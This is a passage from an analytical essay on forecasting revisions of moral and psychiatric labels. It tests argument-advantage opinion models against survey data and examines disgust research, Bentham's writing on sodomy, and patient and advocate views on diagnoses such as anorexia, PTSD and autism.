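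logit(*y* at time *t*) = logit(*y* at time *t* − 1) + *c* + error,

where *c* is the drift, the steady push on the opinion in each period. The researchers compare three ways of setting it. One is to assume that it is zero, which amounts to forecasting no change. Another is to project the opinion's own past trend. The third uses its argument advantage:

*c* = α + β × advantage.

α and β come from estimating the past trend of each opinion and fitting a straight line to those trends, plotted against the advantages. For data up to 2018, covering 97 opinions, α was 0.00 and β was 0.24. The argument forecast therefore also uses history, but only through the general rate at which advantages turn into converts. The method can forecast opinion on an issue that no pollster has asked about.

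For example, an opinion with 40 percent support and an advantage of 0.3 starts at a logit of −0.41 and drifts upward by 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072 per period. Strimling and his coauthors refer only to a "time unit", but they count time in calendar years, so a period should be one year. Ten years then add 0.72, which raises the logit to 0.31 and support to 58 percent. If a period were instead the two years between survey waves, support would reach only 49 percent after ten years.

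In Gallup's yearly figures (2024), the share of Americans who called gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable rose from 40 percent in 2001 to 56 percent in 2011, close to the 58 percent above. An advantage near the top of the observed range is a fair guess for this question, since homosexuality had the largest advantage of the 33 issues that Strimling and colleagues later rated for their global study. Most issues should move more slowly. With an advantage of 0.16, support would grow from 40 to 49 percent in ten years.

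### How well the forecasts did

Strimling and his coauthors first tested how well each method would have predicted American opinion on 63 issues in 2018, starting from 2010, 2012, 2014 or 2016. The figures below are mean squared errors in percentage points, so lower is better.

| Data up to | Argument advantage | Own past trend | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 19.9 | 27.8 | 44.9 |
| 2012 | 25.1 | 27.8 | 44.7 |
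| 2014 | 15.5 | 18.3 | 22.9 |
| 2016 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 8.6 |

Over eight years, the forecast based on arguments was typically off by about 4.5 points, compared with 5.3 for a forecast that extended the existing trend and 6.7 for one that assumed no change. Over two years, it was not meaningfully more accurate than the trend forecast, because opinions barely change in that time and sampling error is much larger than the difference between the forecasts.

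A strict backtest would use only information available before the outcome, but Vartanova and colleagues published most of the argument ratings in 2021, after the opinion changes the ratings were supposed to predict. People who have watched gay marriage win may find it easier to see the fairness argument for it. The agreement between liberals and conservatives makes this less worrying, but both groups lived through the same decade. In their global study, Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether argument advantages stay the same over time.

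The forecast they registered in advance does not have this problem. Before the next General Social Survey data came out, the researchers published predictions for 102 opinions and committed to testing whether these beat a forecast of no change. The pandemic had already delayed the survey until the winter and spring of 2020–21 and moved it from face-to-face interviews to the web. The response rate was 17 percent, down from 60 percent in 2018. The new data covered 60 of the 102 opinions.

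In Strimling and colleagues' own test, the argument forecast was only slightly more accurate than assuming no change. The mean squared errors were 29.7 and 32.7, or typical misses of 5.4 and 5.7 points. Projecting past trends also scored 29.7. The argument forecast got the direction of change right for 68 percent of the opinions and the trend projection for 60 percent, a difference of about five questions out of 60. The argument forecast did better than guessing, but this doesn't establish that knowing the arguments adds much to knowing the trend.

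The researchers attribute part of the error to the attack on the Capitol and the protests after the murder of George Floyd. When they excluded 14 questions on related subjects, such as police violence and free speech for people who advocate a military takeover, the argument forecast was right about direction 76 percent of the time and the trend projection 61 percent. These figures deserve less weight because the exclusion was not part of the registered plan, and a forecaster can't know in advance which questions the news will affect.

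The results for particular subjects matter more here than the average. On homosexuality, the argument forecast had a squared error of 3.7, far below the 14.9 for a forecast of no change. On suicide, it did slightly worse than the no-change forecast, with an error of 5.1 against 4.6.

The theory has predicted changes in opinion reasonably well outside the United States. In their global study, Strimling and colleagues estimated how opinion had moved on 33 issues in 94 societies, and found a correlation of 0.63 between this movement and argument advantage. Acceptance of homosexuality grew fastest, by about 0.65 logit units a decade, which means the odds that a person accepts it nearly doubled each decade. The prediction was most wrong for the view that immigrants should have the same rights as citizens, which lost support despite having one of the largest argument advantages on the list.

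The arguments from authority, loyalty and purity had a correlation of −0.65 with the same changes, nearly the opposite of the correlation for harm and fairness arguments. When one side of an issue has the harm and fairness arguments, the other side often has the purity arguments, so it is hard to tell from these data whether people are moving toward the former or away from the latter.

A correlation of 0.63 across many issues also allows large errors on any single issue. A value learner usually has to assess one label at a time, and on an exception like immigrants' rights, it would make a confident prediction in the wrong direction.

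### Acceptance of same-sex relations has fallen

The published forecasts run to 2030, so anyone can keep scoring them. NORC, the research organization that runs the General Social Survey, announced the release of the 2024 data in *America’s Social Mirror* (2025). Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the forecasts with the 2022 or 2024 waves. The survey was conducted mainly on the web in 2021 and then through a mix of web, telephone and face-to-face interviews, which would complicate a comparison.

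Meanwhile, the trend in the theory's best example has reversed. According to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), the share of Americans who consider gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable peaked at 71 percent in 2022, dropped to 64 percent a year later and stood at 62 percent in May 2026. Support for same-sex marriage fell from 71 to 65 percent. Republicans' acceptance of same-sex relations fell the most, by 21 points to 35 percent, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

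The formula that worked for 2001 to 2011 fails badly for 2016 to 2026. Gallup's figure for 2016 was 60 percent. With an advantage of 0.3, the formula predicts about 75 percent support by 2026, but the actual figure was 62 percent. The formula missed by 13 points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by only two.

Strimling and his coauthors argue that political events shift opinion temporarily, while arguments influence it constantly and determine its direction in the long run. Gallup connects the decline with conservative leaders' campaign against diversity programs, which would count as such an event. The fairness argument for gay rights hasn't obviously changed since 2022, so on this view acceptance should start growing again.

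That could be true, but without a time limit the same answer could be used to explain away any result. Acceptance has also stalled on other issues, so a single campaign is a less complete explanation. Gallup found that acceptance of sex between teenagers rose from 32 percent in 2013 to 46 percent in 2022 and has since slipped to 41 percent, and that acceptance of polygamy has also stopped rising. If acceptance of same-sex relations is still below its 2022 peak in 2030, the theory will have failed on the issue where its advantage was greatest.

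None of this means that the old judgment is returning. A clear majority still accepts same-sex relations, and PRRI's *Mapping Support for LGBTQ Rights Across the 50 States*, from another polling organization, puts support for same-sex marriage at 65 percent in 2025, up from 53 percent in 2015. But a forecaster who assumes that acceptance of harmless behavior can only rise will be too confident about when a judgment will be revised.

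### The harm that people believed in

The argument so far depends on people being able to tell when a condition harms nobody. Judging by the CBS poll and Charles Socarides's fears for the survival of society, many Americans in the 1960s could not. If a researcher had asked them in 1968 whether the sign was present, they would have said no.

The psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray argue that people understand wrongdoing as one party hurting another, so someone who condemns an act will tend to sincerely believe it has a victim, such as children, society, or the wrongdoer's own future self. If condemnation helps produce the belief in harm, then people who apply a label to a condition are partly restating the label when they say the condition is harmful.

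Arguments from harm are also easy to construct. For their experiment, Jansson and Strimling produced a short argument from harm or fairness for each of nine positions, including banning pornography, sparing the military from funding cuts and denying people a right to end their own lives. Argument advantage accounts for this because it compares the arguments on both sides, but it still measures what people believe about those arguments at the time of the survey.

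Old survey data suggest that this matters. The General Social Survey's *homosex* table gives the answers to a question about sex between adults of the same sex. In 1973, 11 percent of those who chose one of the four main answers said it was "not wrong at all". In 1990 the figure was still only 13 percent. After that it climbed to 57 percent in 2018 and about 61 percent in 2022. (These are unweighted counts, so the published percentages may differ slightly.)

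A constant drift can't produce that pattern. With an advantage of 0.3 throughout, support would have reached about 30 percent by 1990. Perhaps the advantage was much smaller in the 1970s because people still believed there were victims. Or perhaps few people heard the arguments while most gay people kept quiet about their lives, in which case the theory's first assumption failed. The AIDS epidemic may also have set acceptance back. The counts can't separate these explanations, but under any of them, a forecaster using today's ratings in 1973 would have expected the change much too early.

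The sign is more usable if it depends not on opinions about harm but on whether there is an identifiable victim, meaning someone other than the labelled person who did not consent and who suffers a loss that an outsider could verify. Someone could have applied this test to the 1968 page in 1970. A stranger confronted by an exhibitionist would count as a victim, but the society Socarides considered threatened would not, because he could not point to anyone whom two men living together had injured.

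Even this version has hard cases. If a voyeur watches a woman through a window, she has not consented, but people will disagree about what she has lost if she never finds out.

### Harm to the patient

Many diagnoses describe conditions that hurt only the people who have them. Hardly anyone campaigns to withdraw the diagnosis of panic disorder or insomnia, for example, because the patients want to be rid of the condition. Harmlessness to others therefore predicts revision less well across a whole diagnostic manual than on a page where half the entries can involve an unwilling victim.

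The reverse inference, that a diagnosis will be kept if it involves a clear victim, looks safer. Four entries on the 1968 page can involve an unwilling victim, and all four still have their own diagnosis in both manuals, although the World Health Organization narrowed sadism to its coercive form. Four is a small number, and the circularity applies to these entries too. Still, forecasters have a reason to lower the probability of withdrawal when there is a clear victim. When there is none, they should raise it only a little until other evidence comes in.

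Argument advantage doesn't distinguish harm to others from harm to oneself. Its list of arguments includes "someone suffers emotionally" without specifying who, and it covers fairness and liberty as well as harm. In the global study, the view that suicide can be justified had an advantage of 0.18, about the same as for abortion, although suicide is as harmful to the person as anything could be. Acceptance of suicide has also grown in much of the world, but it would be a serious mistake to infer from these findings that psychiatrists will stop treating suicidal thoughts as a symptom.

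### The public and the psychiatrists

Psychiatrists and the public can change their minds decades apart. In 1973, when the American Psychiatric Association's trustees voted to remove homosexuality from the diagnostic manual, 74 percent of those who answered the General Social Survey question said that same-sex relations were "always wrong". In 1987, when the Association dropped the last remaining diagnosis related to homosexuality, the figure was 78 percent, so the public had not yet begun to change its mind.

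In 2019, the World Health Organization's member states also agreed to move the diagnosis given to trans people out of the ICD's chapter on mental disorders. The share of Americans who called changing one's gender morally acceptable fell from 46 percent in 2021, when Gallup first asked, to 38 percent in 2026. Someone who used that trend to predict the next edition of the ICD might well get the direction wrong.

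Argument advantage is therefore most useful for labels that the public applies, such as calling a choice shameful or foolish. For a diagnosis, it can at most indicate how much outside pressure a committee may face, and from which side. Researchers could better forecast changes to diagnoses by asking clinicians which arguments on the same list support calling a condition a disorder and which count against it. They would also need to add arguments about distress, impairment and access to treatment, which committees give as reasons for keeping a diagnosis but which the present list omits.

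## The second sign: a case that rests on disgust

People often keep condemning something after they have failed to name a victim, and disgust is usually suspected as the cause. But a judgment can be connected with disgust in different ways. The people who apply a label may simply feel disgust as well, their disgust may make them apply it, or the label may have no good reason behind it once the disgust is set aside. Humans avoided rotten meat for thousands of years before anyone knew about bacteria, so a judgment can come from disgust and still be right. Only the lack of any other good reason should mark a label as fragile.

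### Bentham looks for a reason

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote his essay on sodomy, *Offences Against One's Self* (1978), in about 1785, when the courts could hang a man for the act. Bentham judged laws by their effect on people's happiness. He said he had been tormenting himself for years to find a ground for punishing it so severely, and could find none.

Bentham began by asking who got hurt. He reasoned that both partners were willing, so the act caused them no pain, and that nobody else had anything to fear from it. He then went through the reasons other writers had published. Montesquieu thought that sodomy weakened men. Bentham knew of no physiological evidence for this, and pointed out that the Greeks and Romans, among whom the practice was common, were reputed to be braver and stouter than any modern nation. Voltaire feared that it would end the human race if it became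 general. Bentham replied that this was truer of celibacy, so anyone who would burn sodomites for the sake of the population ought to roast monks over a slow fire. He took the charge that sodomy robbed women of husbands more seriously. He thought the loss would be small, but agreed that a real danger of this kind would be a good reason to discourage the practice.

The stated reasons were so weak that Bentham suspected they were not the real ones. Legislators who care about harm should punish the most obvious harms first, yet England made sodomy a capital crime when the only penalty for maliciously destroying property was still compensation. He concluded that the wish to punish seemed to have "no other ground than the antipathy" of those with the power to do it.

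Bentham felt the antipathy himself, and called the act odious and disgusting to anyone who thought about it. Yet he compared the man who commits it to a man who loves carrion, and said such a taste was none of his own business as long as he could have fresh meat himself. He counted onlookers' distress as a real harm, but thought it rested on prejudice, so better information could relieve it. He also argued that if dislike alone could justify punishment, a Protestant would have no grounds for condemning the Portuguese for burning Jews.

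The essay stayed unpublished in Bentham's lifetime, and Parliament did not decriminalize sex between men in England and Wales until 1967, about 182 years after he wrote it. A reader of the manuscript who forecast repeal within ten years, and renewed the forecast each time it failed, would have been wrong 18 times in a row. A sound argument that a judgment has no basis is very little help in predicting when people will drop it.

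Bentham's argument also concerned punishment, not illness. He still called the taste depraved and blamed it on schools keeping boys away from girls, so he might well have accepted a diagnosis.

### Do people condemn without reasons?

If people commonly condemned disgusting acts for no reason, every label that involves disgust would look weak from the start. The best-known evidence that they do is Björklund, Haidt and Murphy's *Moral dumbfounding* (2000), which reports interviews with about 30 students at the University of Virginia. The students heard a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterward. An interviewer then challenged every reason a student gave for disapproving.

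According to Stanley (2019), 20 percent of the students said at first that what Julie and Mark did was OK. Even after those who objected had failed to justify their objections, only 32 percent said so. Many of those who still objected fell back on saying that they just knew it was wrong. Jonathan Haidt, one of the researchers, calls this state moral dumbfounding. Stanley notes that researchers have found similar effects for other taboos, including homosexuality and eating a pet dog.

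Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, reply that the students did have reasons, but that the interviewer had disallowed them. They gave 28 students a similar interview. Twenty-one disapproved, and none of the 19 who heard the counterarguments changed their minds. Fifteen agreed at some point that they had no strong reason but felt it was wrong, which looks just like dumbfounding. Yet all 21 said they could not believe that the siblings and those close to them would suffer no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the contradiction, most explained that they had felt pressed to answer as if no harm could happen.

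In their next study, they tried to count the people who truly had no reason. Over several weeks, 53 students answered separate surveys about the story, whether they believed it was harmless, and whether breaking a moral norm is wrong when nobody gets hurt. Only 14 believed both that no harm would follow and that harmless violations were acceptable. Four of those 14 had condemned the siblings anyway, and after follow-up interviews only one still condemned them and could not resolve the contradiction. Students who doubted that the siblings' relationship would survive were much more likely to disapprove. Once the researchers controlled for that doubt, disgust was no longer a statistically significant predictor of disapproval.

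*Reasons or rationalizations* objects that endorsing a reason doesn't show that it guided the judgment. A student may condemn incest because it revolts her and tick "harm" only when a survey offers it. In two of the studies in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) found that between 16 and 32 percent of participants were dumbfounded. The rate depended on the sample and on whether they counted only people who admitted to having no reason or also those who merely repeated that the act was wrong.

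Both sides, though, are disagreeing about what goes on in one person's head during an interview, which is the wrong thing for a forecaster to measure. A judgment can have good reasons that most of its supporters couldn't state. Royzman and his coauthors compare the siblings to a drunk driver who happens to get home safely. Anyone can condemn the driver for what might have happened, and a rule against incest can likewise rest on the damage that incest tends to do to families. The incest taboo remains firmly in place even though it produced the most famous cases of dumbfounding.

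### Does disgust make people judge more harshly?

To test whether disgust causes condemnation, psychologists have disgusted people with something irrelevant and then asked them to judge a moral offense. They have used a foul spray, a filthy desk and a film scene in which a man digs through a public toilet. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, pooled 50 such studies, 19 of them unpublished. They measured the effect as *d*, the difference between the disgusted and control groups' judgments in standard deviations. A *d* of 0.2 is conventionally considered small.

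| Studies included | Effect (*d*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 0.11 | 0.04 to 0.19 |
| 31 published | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.27 |
| 19 unpublished | 0.03 | −0.09 to 0.16 |
| Published, corrected for publication bias | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.10 |

The correction in the last row assumes that small studies miss the true effect equally in both directions. If the published ones miss mostly on the high side, the ones that missed on the low side probably went unpublished. The method estimated that ten were missing, and the effect vanished when it filled them in.

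Even an effect size of 0.11 may be too high, because a participant at a filthy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter as well as disgusted. The effect was no larger for offenses against sexual or bodily purity, although most theories would predict a larger one there. Foul tastes and smells did have a clearer effect than pictures or memories.

*Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025) reports a much larger average effect of 0.40 from 101 studies. It uses a slightly different measure, *g*, but the two are comparable. About half of the studies are correlational, so they can't show that disgust caused anything. For temporary disgust alone, the average was 0.30. The paper includes only peer-reviewed articles, which excludes the unpublished studies where Landy and Goodwin found almost no effect. Its own checks found little sign of publication bias,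 so the disagreement is real, but Landy and Goodwin's older analysis is the better guide to causation because it includes unpublished experiments.

We can't learn much from either result about a psychiatrist who is disgusted by the condition he is diagnosing, because a bad smell in the laboratory is a poor substitute for that disgust. Landy and Goodwin accept that emotion could still matter in ways these experiments miss.

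Other researchers compare people who are easily disgusted with people who are not. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined 512 estimates from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23 between disgust sensitivity and harsh moral judgment, so disgust sensitivity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in how harshly people judge. *Re-evaluating moral disgust* (2019) argues that even this link isn't specific to disgust, because people who are sensitive to many kinds of feeling give more extreme judgments of many kinds.

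Salvo and his coauthors cite half a dozen studies that link disgust with prejudice against gay people, and Landy and Goodwin mention one in which easily disgusted people were more likely to oppose gay marriage. But conservatives tend to be more easily disgusted and more punitive, so politics could explain part of the link.

The connection also varies by region. Across moral issues of all kinds, Salvo and colleagues found an average effect of 0.43 in 80 studies from Europe and North America. In 16 studies from China, Singapore and Taiwan, it was 0.06, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. The studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of culture. Still, a forecaster who learned from American cases how much disgust matters should be slow to apply that lesson to a label in China.

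### Wisdom or prejudice

The bioethicist Leon Kass defended disgust in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), an essay against human cloning. He conceded that revulsion is not an argument, and that people now calmly accept some things that used to revolt them. But he thought that in crucial cases revulsion expresses a wisdom that people can't fully articulate through reason. His examples included incest between father and daughter, sex with animals and eating human flesh. Kass argued that people's inability to fully justify their horror at these acts is no reason to distrust it.

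The philosopher Martha Nussbaum took nearly the opposite view in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004). She argued that anger involves the thought that someone has done wrongful damage, which other people can check, while disgust involves the thought of contamination, which often has little to do with real danger. Majorities have repeatedly directed disgust at groups they looked down on, including Jews, women and gay men. She therefore gave disgust almost no weight as a reason for making something illegal.

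Each of them chose examples that suited the argument. Bentham's examples are less convenient, because he listed sodomy among five "offences of impurity" without knowing how any of them would later be judged. The others were sex with a corpse, sex with an animal, sex using an "improper part" of the body, and masturbation. English law now allows consenting adults to do three of the five in private, but it still forbids sex with corpses and with animals.

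Bentham called the whole catalogue disgusting. Disgust was present in all three judgments that changed and in both that lasted, so its likelihood ratio is exactly 1. On this tiny list, knowing that people found an act disgusting would not have helped predict which judgments would change. The same is true of the 1968 page of sexual deviations, if most readers at the time found every entry at least somewhat repellent.

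Bentham's own argument would have done no better, since he expected that settling the case of sodomy would mostly settle the rest. The jurist William Blackstone had classed sex with a cow as an offense against security, and Bentham remarked that Blackstone didn't say whose security. Defenders of the present ban have a better answer, which is that the animal may suffer and can't consent. The judgment survived because people found good reasons for it, and someone who had read only Blackstone couldn't have counted on that.

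Kass is right that disgust sometimes marks a real objection that nobody has yet managed to state. But he offers no way to identify those cases in advance, and someone in 1785 could have used the same argument to defend hanging people for sodomy. Nussbaum is right that disgust adds nothing to the case for labeling something disordered or irrational. But a judgment accompanied by disgust can still be correct, and a value learner that discounted all such judgments would also discount the incest taboo.

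An unsupported judgment may also persist. Suppose a man dies of natural causes, having agreed in writing that his friends may eat him. Apart from disgust, the reasons against eating him are fairly weak (some risk of disease, some distress to his relatives). Yet a forecaster would be foolish to expect the taboo on cannibalism to disappear, because hardly anyone wants to challenge it.

### Taking the disgust out of the argument

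A forecaster can check whether a label has anything else behind it without guessing at anyone's motives:

1. Choose a cutoff date and collect the reasons that the label's most capable defenders had published by then, in manuals, textbooks and journals. Break each passage into single claims.
2. Remove the claims that appeal to disgust, purity or unnaturalness. Keep any claim about harm or impairment, even if its author was obviously disgusted.
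3. Check the evidence that existed for the remaining claims at the cutoff date. Discard bare assertions, and discard any reason that would apply equally well to something nobody labels, as the population argument applied to monks.
4. Ask whether what remains would persuade a neutral committee to introduce the label if it didn't already exist. If not, the sign is present.

"Unnatural" can be a polite word for disgusting. It can also mean only that something isn't necessary for survival, and Bentham observed that a taste for music is unnatural in that sense too. But a psychiatrist may mean that some biological or mental function has failed, which is a serious theory of what a disorder is. Coders should keep the claim if it specifies the function, and then look for evidence that the function has failed.

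Removing appeals to disgust would have barely weakened the psychiatric case against homosexuality in 1970, since Socarides and his allies relied on other arguments. The case would have looked weak when the coders checked its evidence, which came largely from unhappy patients. The procedure therefore tests for weak evidence, and it could pick out a label that disgusts nobody. Disgust is mainly useful as a hint about where to look, since people who find something revolting may not ask for much proof that it is also harmful.

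Nobody appears to have run this test on a full list of diagnoses, so its likelihood ratio is unknown. The ratio could easily be low, since many obscure diagnoses may rest on thin evidence and survive because no one has bothered to challenge them.

### One sentence from Montesquieu

In the passage that Bentham quotes, Montesquieu held that the law should forbid sodomy if only for "giving to the one sex the weaknesses of the other", and for "paving the way by a scandalous youth for an infamous old age". Suppose two coders assess this argument with a cutoff date of 1785.

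The first coder reads "weaknesses" as physical debility, which is a claim about harm, so she keeps it, as Bentham did. She also keeps the remark about old age because she considers a ruined reputation a real loss. She then finds no physiological evidence for the debility, and the military record of the Greeks counts against it. The damage to reputation is real, but it exists only because people already condemn the practice, so it can't justify the condemnation. She discards both claims and marks the sign as present.

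The second coder thinks Montesquieu is simply appalled by men who behave like women. He removes the remark about weakness as an appeal to unnaturalness, and "scandalous" and "infamous" as expressions of disgust. He has nothing left to check, so he also marks the sign as present. The two coders disagree about every claim but reach the same verdict, so a study that uses this procedure should report how often its coders agree on the claims as well as on the verdict.

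A third coder could change the verdict. Cesare Beccaria, an Italian legal reformer who opposed cruel punishments, also believed that the practice brought on premature old age. A reader in 1785 might have taken the agreement of two eminent authors as evidence of medical harm, and a coder who accepted that evidence would have marked the sign as absent. Modern coders will be tempted to dismiss Beccaria at once because they know the judgment was later revised.

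Written instructions can reduce such disagreements but won't remove them. When two coders for Royzman and colleagues classified students' reasons for thinking that breaking a moral norm is always wrong, they agreed 82 percent of the time before discussing the rest. Landy and Goodwin left out a handful of acts, including driving to work instead of walking, because they couldn't decide whether these were offenses against purity. Where coders still disagree about whether a label has any support left, the forecaster should keep both verdicts and move the probability less than if the coders had agreed.

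## The third sign: the labeled people's own view

Frank Kameny complained that psychiatrists had consulted almost everyone about homosexuality except homosexuals. A forecaster who consults the labeled people also has to know how much weight to give their answers. A man in the middle of a manic episode may insist that he has never felt better while he spends his savings on racehorses. His objection to the diagnosis of bipolar disorder is almost no evidence that psychiatrists will drop it. The labeled people's view is useful as a sign only if a forecaster can distinguish Kameny's objection from the manic man's without first deciding which diagnosis is correct.

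### Four questions in one

Asking whether people "endorse" a condition runs four questions together:

1. Do they value the condition, or would they rather be without it?
2. Do they reject the label?
3. Do they still think the same after the condition has passed?
4. Do those who speak publicly represent those who don't?

People can dislike their condition and still reject the label. A widow, for example, may hate her grief but take offense if a psychiatrist calls it a disorder. People often change their minds when they recover, and interviews tend to leave out those who are too ill to take part.

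A value learner mainly needs to know whether labeled people value their condition, because that determines whether it should help them keep the condition or get rid of it. Whether they reject the label is more useful for forecasting the next diagnostic manual, since the label is what they will campaign about.

### Campaigns against labels, and for them

Asexual people feel little or no sexual attraction to anyone. Psychiatrists have long treated a lack of sexual desire as a symptom. *Counseling Aces*, which is about asexual clients in China, describes how this led them to treat asexuality as an illness. While the American Psychiatric Association was preparing DSM-5, members of AVEN, an online asexual community, formed a task force to advise it. According to *Cognitive processing of sexual cues in asexual individuals and heterosexual women*, the task force asked for a clause excluding people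 who identify as asexual from any diagnosis of low desire.

They got most of what they wanted. Under DSM-5, clinicians should not diagnose a woman with a desire disorder if her identification as asexual better explains her lifelong lack of desire, and a similar exception applies to men. The Association narrowed the diagnoses but kept them.

Some evidence supports the exception. *Asexuality vs. sexual interest/arousal disorder* reports that asexual people usually describe a lifelong lack of interest and seldom seek treatment for it, while most women with the disorder remember wanting sex more than they do now. Asexual people may be unhappy about how others treat them, but that is different from being unhappy about their lack of interest. The exception's weakness is that a woman who has never heard of asexuality can't identify as asexual, so she could receive a diagnosis that another woman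 with the same history would avoid.

Vietnam War veterans, by contrast, campaigned for a diagnosis to be added. The first DSM had included "gross stress reaction", for people who broke down under extreme stress such as combat, but the 1968 edition left it out. In the early 1970s, veterans began meeting in discussion groups with sympathetic psychiatrists, notably Chaim Shatan and Robert Jay Lifton, who joined their campaign. The American Psychiatric Association added post-traumatic stress disorder in 1980, nearly restoring the diagnosis it had dropped.

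None of the veterans valued their nightmares. They wanted the label because it meant that the war, and not some weakness in the soldier, had caused them, and because it strengthened their claims to treatment and compensation. A forecaster who knew that the veterans were organized and angry, but not what they wanted, would have got the direction of the revision wrong.

Many trans people wanted to keep a diagnosis but not have it classified as a mental disorder. *Trans health care from a depathologization and human rights perspective* describes activists who demanded that the DSM and ICD stop classifying them as mentally disordered, but feared that losing the diagnosis altogether would leave people without publicly funded care. Before the World Health Organization finished ICD-11, researchers surveyed 628 people in the Netherlands, Belgium and the United Kingdom, mostly trans people and their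 partners or relatives. *Gender Incongruence of Adolescence and Adulthood* reports that many of them wanted the diagnosis for adolescents and adults moved out of the mental disorders, but only a few wanted it removed from the ICD.

Views on the childhood diagnosis were different. In *Gender Incongruence of Childhood*, 42.9 percent of the trans group said that if the diagnosis left the mental health chapter, it should leave the ICD as well, while 33.6 percent wanted to keep it. A likely reason is that children before puberty don't need a diagnosis to get hormones or surgery. *How gender dysphoria and incongruence became medical diagnoses* explains that the World Health Organization moved both diagnoses rather than deleting them, to preserve access to care. The survey would have been a poor guide to what happened to the childhood diagnosis, though a good one for the adult diagnosis.

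### Valuing a condition while ill

People with anorexia nervosa restrict their food until they are dangerously underweight, and some value the illness. Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope and their colleagues interviewed young women with the condition in the early 2000s. Some put thinness above their health or even their lives, and some felt that anorexia had become part of who they were. Many could still explain the risks clearly, so they would have passed a standard test of whether a patient can understand and reason about treatment.

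But people who value their anorexia are rarely content with it. One of Hope's interviewees, quoted in *A non-ideal authenticity-based conceptualization of personal autonomy*, described "two bits of you that are you all the time", one terrified of food and the other wanting to get on without the fear. *Defining Autonomy in Psychiatry* summarizes these interviews as accounts of a struggle rather than of a satisfying life choice. In *Being and doing anorexia nervosa*, the author recalls leaving a specialist unit and trying to become anorexic again, without being sure why.

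Labeled people's views can change a good deal later. A participant in *Experiences of externalisation in recovery from Anorexia Nervosa* said that "anorexic values are not my values". *‘Terminal anorexia’* reports that its author would probably have welcomed that proposed diagnosis in early 2022, because it would have felt like permission to die, but later came to hope for a worthwhile life, though without expecting a full cure. Both accounts come from survivors, and nobody can ask those who died whether they would have changed their minds too.

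People with mania or psychosis often don't recognize that they are ill, which psychiatrists call a lack of insight. *Manic episode, aggressive behavior and poor insight* links a lack of insight to involuntary admission among people with bipolar disorder. A lack of insight is a good reason to discount someone's objections, provided the objections aren't the only evidence for it. In *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, South African patients with good insight were more likely to be pleased about their admission. But the insight questionnaire covered whether they had needed to be in hospital, so part of this association comes from how the researchers measured insight.

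### What patients say afterward

Doctors often expect patients they treat against their will to be grateful once they recover, and to agree that the doctors were right. *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* finds an argument based on this expectation, called "retrospective gratitude", in papers going back to 1989.

A modest majority of involuntary patients later say their admission was right. Between 2003 and 2005, researchers recruited 2,326 such patients in 11 European countries and later asked them to rate their admission from 0 (wrong) to 10 (right). After one month, 55 percent answered above the midpoint, and after three months, 63 percent did.

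Only 1,497 patients answered at three months, so the share of the original group who approved could be anywhere from 41 percent, if everyone who had dropped out disapproved, to 76 percent, if they all approved. Half of the eligible patients never entered the study, some because they were too ill and others because they refused.

Approval of admission ranged from 46 percent in Sweden to 86 percent in Italy after three months, and differences in diagnosis, symptoms and the other recorded characteristics didn't explain the gap. In Sweden, approval was lower after three months than after one. These findings suggest that approval doesn't depend mainly on recovering from the illness. How hospitals treat people probably matters as well. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, which covers ten European countries, reports that 57.7 percent of patients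 who received forced medication later approved of their admission, compared with 64.6 percent of the others.

A separate study followed patients from 22 English hospitals for longer. After a year, about half of the original interviewees had dropped out, and only 40 percent of those who remained in the study thought their admission had been justified. Patients' gratitude may fade, or the two studies may have reached different kinds of patients.

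None of these figures measures agreement with a diagnosis. A woman may be glad that a hospital kept her safe and still reject the word "schizophrenia", or she may accept the diagnosis and think that the police should never have brought her in. At most, the figures are evidence against the simple claim that patients reject psychiatry's judgment of them, and against the assumption that they all eventually accept it.

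A lifelong condition has no "afterward", so a forecaster can only ask whether people's views last for years and through a change in circumstances, such as a move to a place where the condition attracts less hostility.

### Who speaks for autistic people?

Neurodiversity advocates regard autism as a natural variation in how minds work. They want research and services to support autistic people, not to make them less autistic. *Defining Profound Autism* (Pitney, 2026) notes that they compare autism to homosexuality. Most of them aren't asking psychiatrists to drop the diagnosis, though the comparison could lead a forecaster to expect that. Pitney quotes Ari Ne'eman of the Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN), who rejects "disease" but is comfortable with "disability".

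Surveys partly support the advocates. In *Whose Expertise Is It?*, autistic participants considered finding a cure much less important than non-autistic participants did. About half of them explained their answers. Of those explanations, 87 percent fitted the neurodiversity view and 15 percent supported a medical one, with some containing both. One participant didn't consider autism a disease but would not deny a cure to others.

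Many families of severely disabled autistic people see the matter differently. In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association merged several diagnoses into autism spectrum disorder, which now covers both people who live independently and people who need care around the clock. In 2021 a commission set up by the medical journal The Lancet proposed the term "profound autism" for people who need constant care. In a report carried by Newsday, Judith Ursitti, president of the Profound Autism Alliance, whose son has profound autism, said that people in this group lack suitable treatment and that most clinical research leaves them out. The National Council on Severe Autism wants a separate category in the DSM, and it says it has a duty to speak for people who can't speak for themselves.

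Autism research underrepresents people with intellectual disabilities. *Selection bias on intellectual ability in autism research* (Russell, Mandy and colleagues, 2019) examined 301 studies from 2016. In those that gave enough information, an estimated 6 percent of autistic participants had an intellectual disability, compared with about half of all autistic people. Any survey that requires people to read and answer questions will have the same bias.

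One father quoted by Pitney goes further and says that anyone able to challenge autism research isn't autistic on a scale he cares to recognize. By that standard, no autistic person's objection could count, because making it would disqualify the person. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *A Primer on the Words We use to Describe Autism* makes the point more carefully, noting that self-advocates by definition communicate better than the most severely impaired people, so their experiences may differ.

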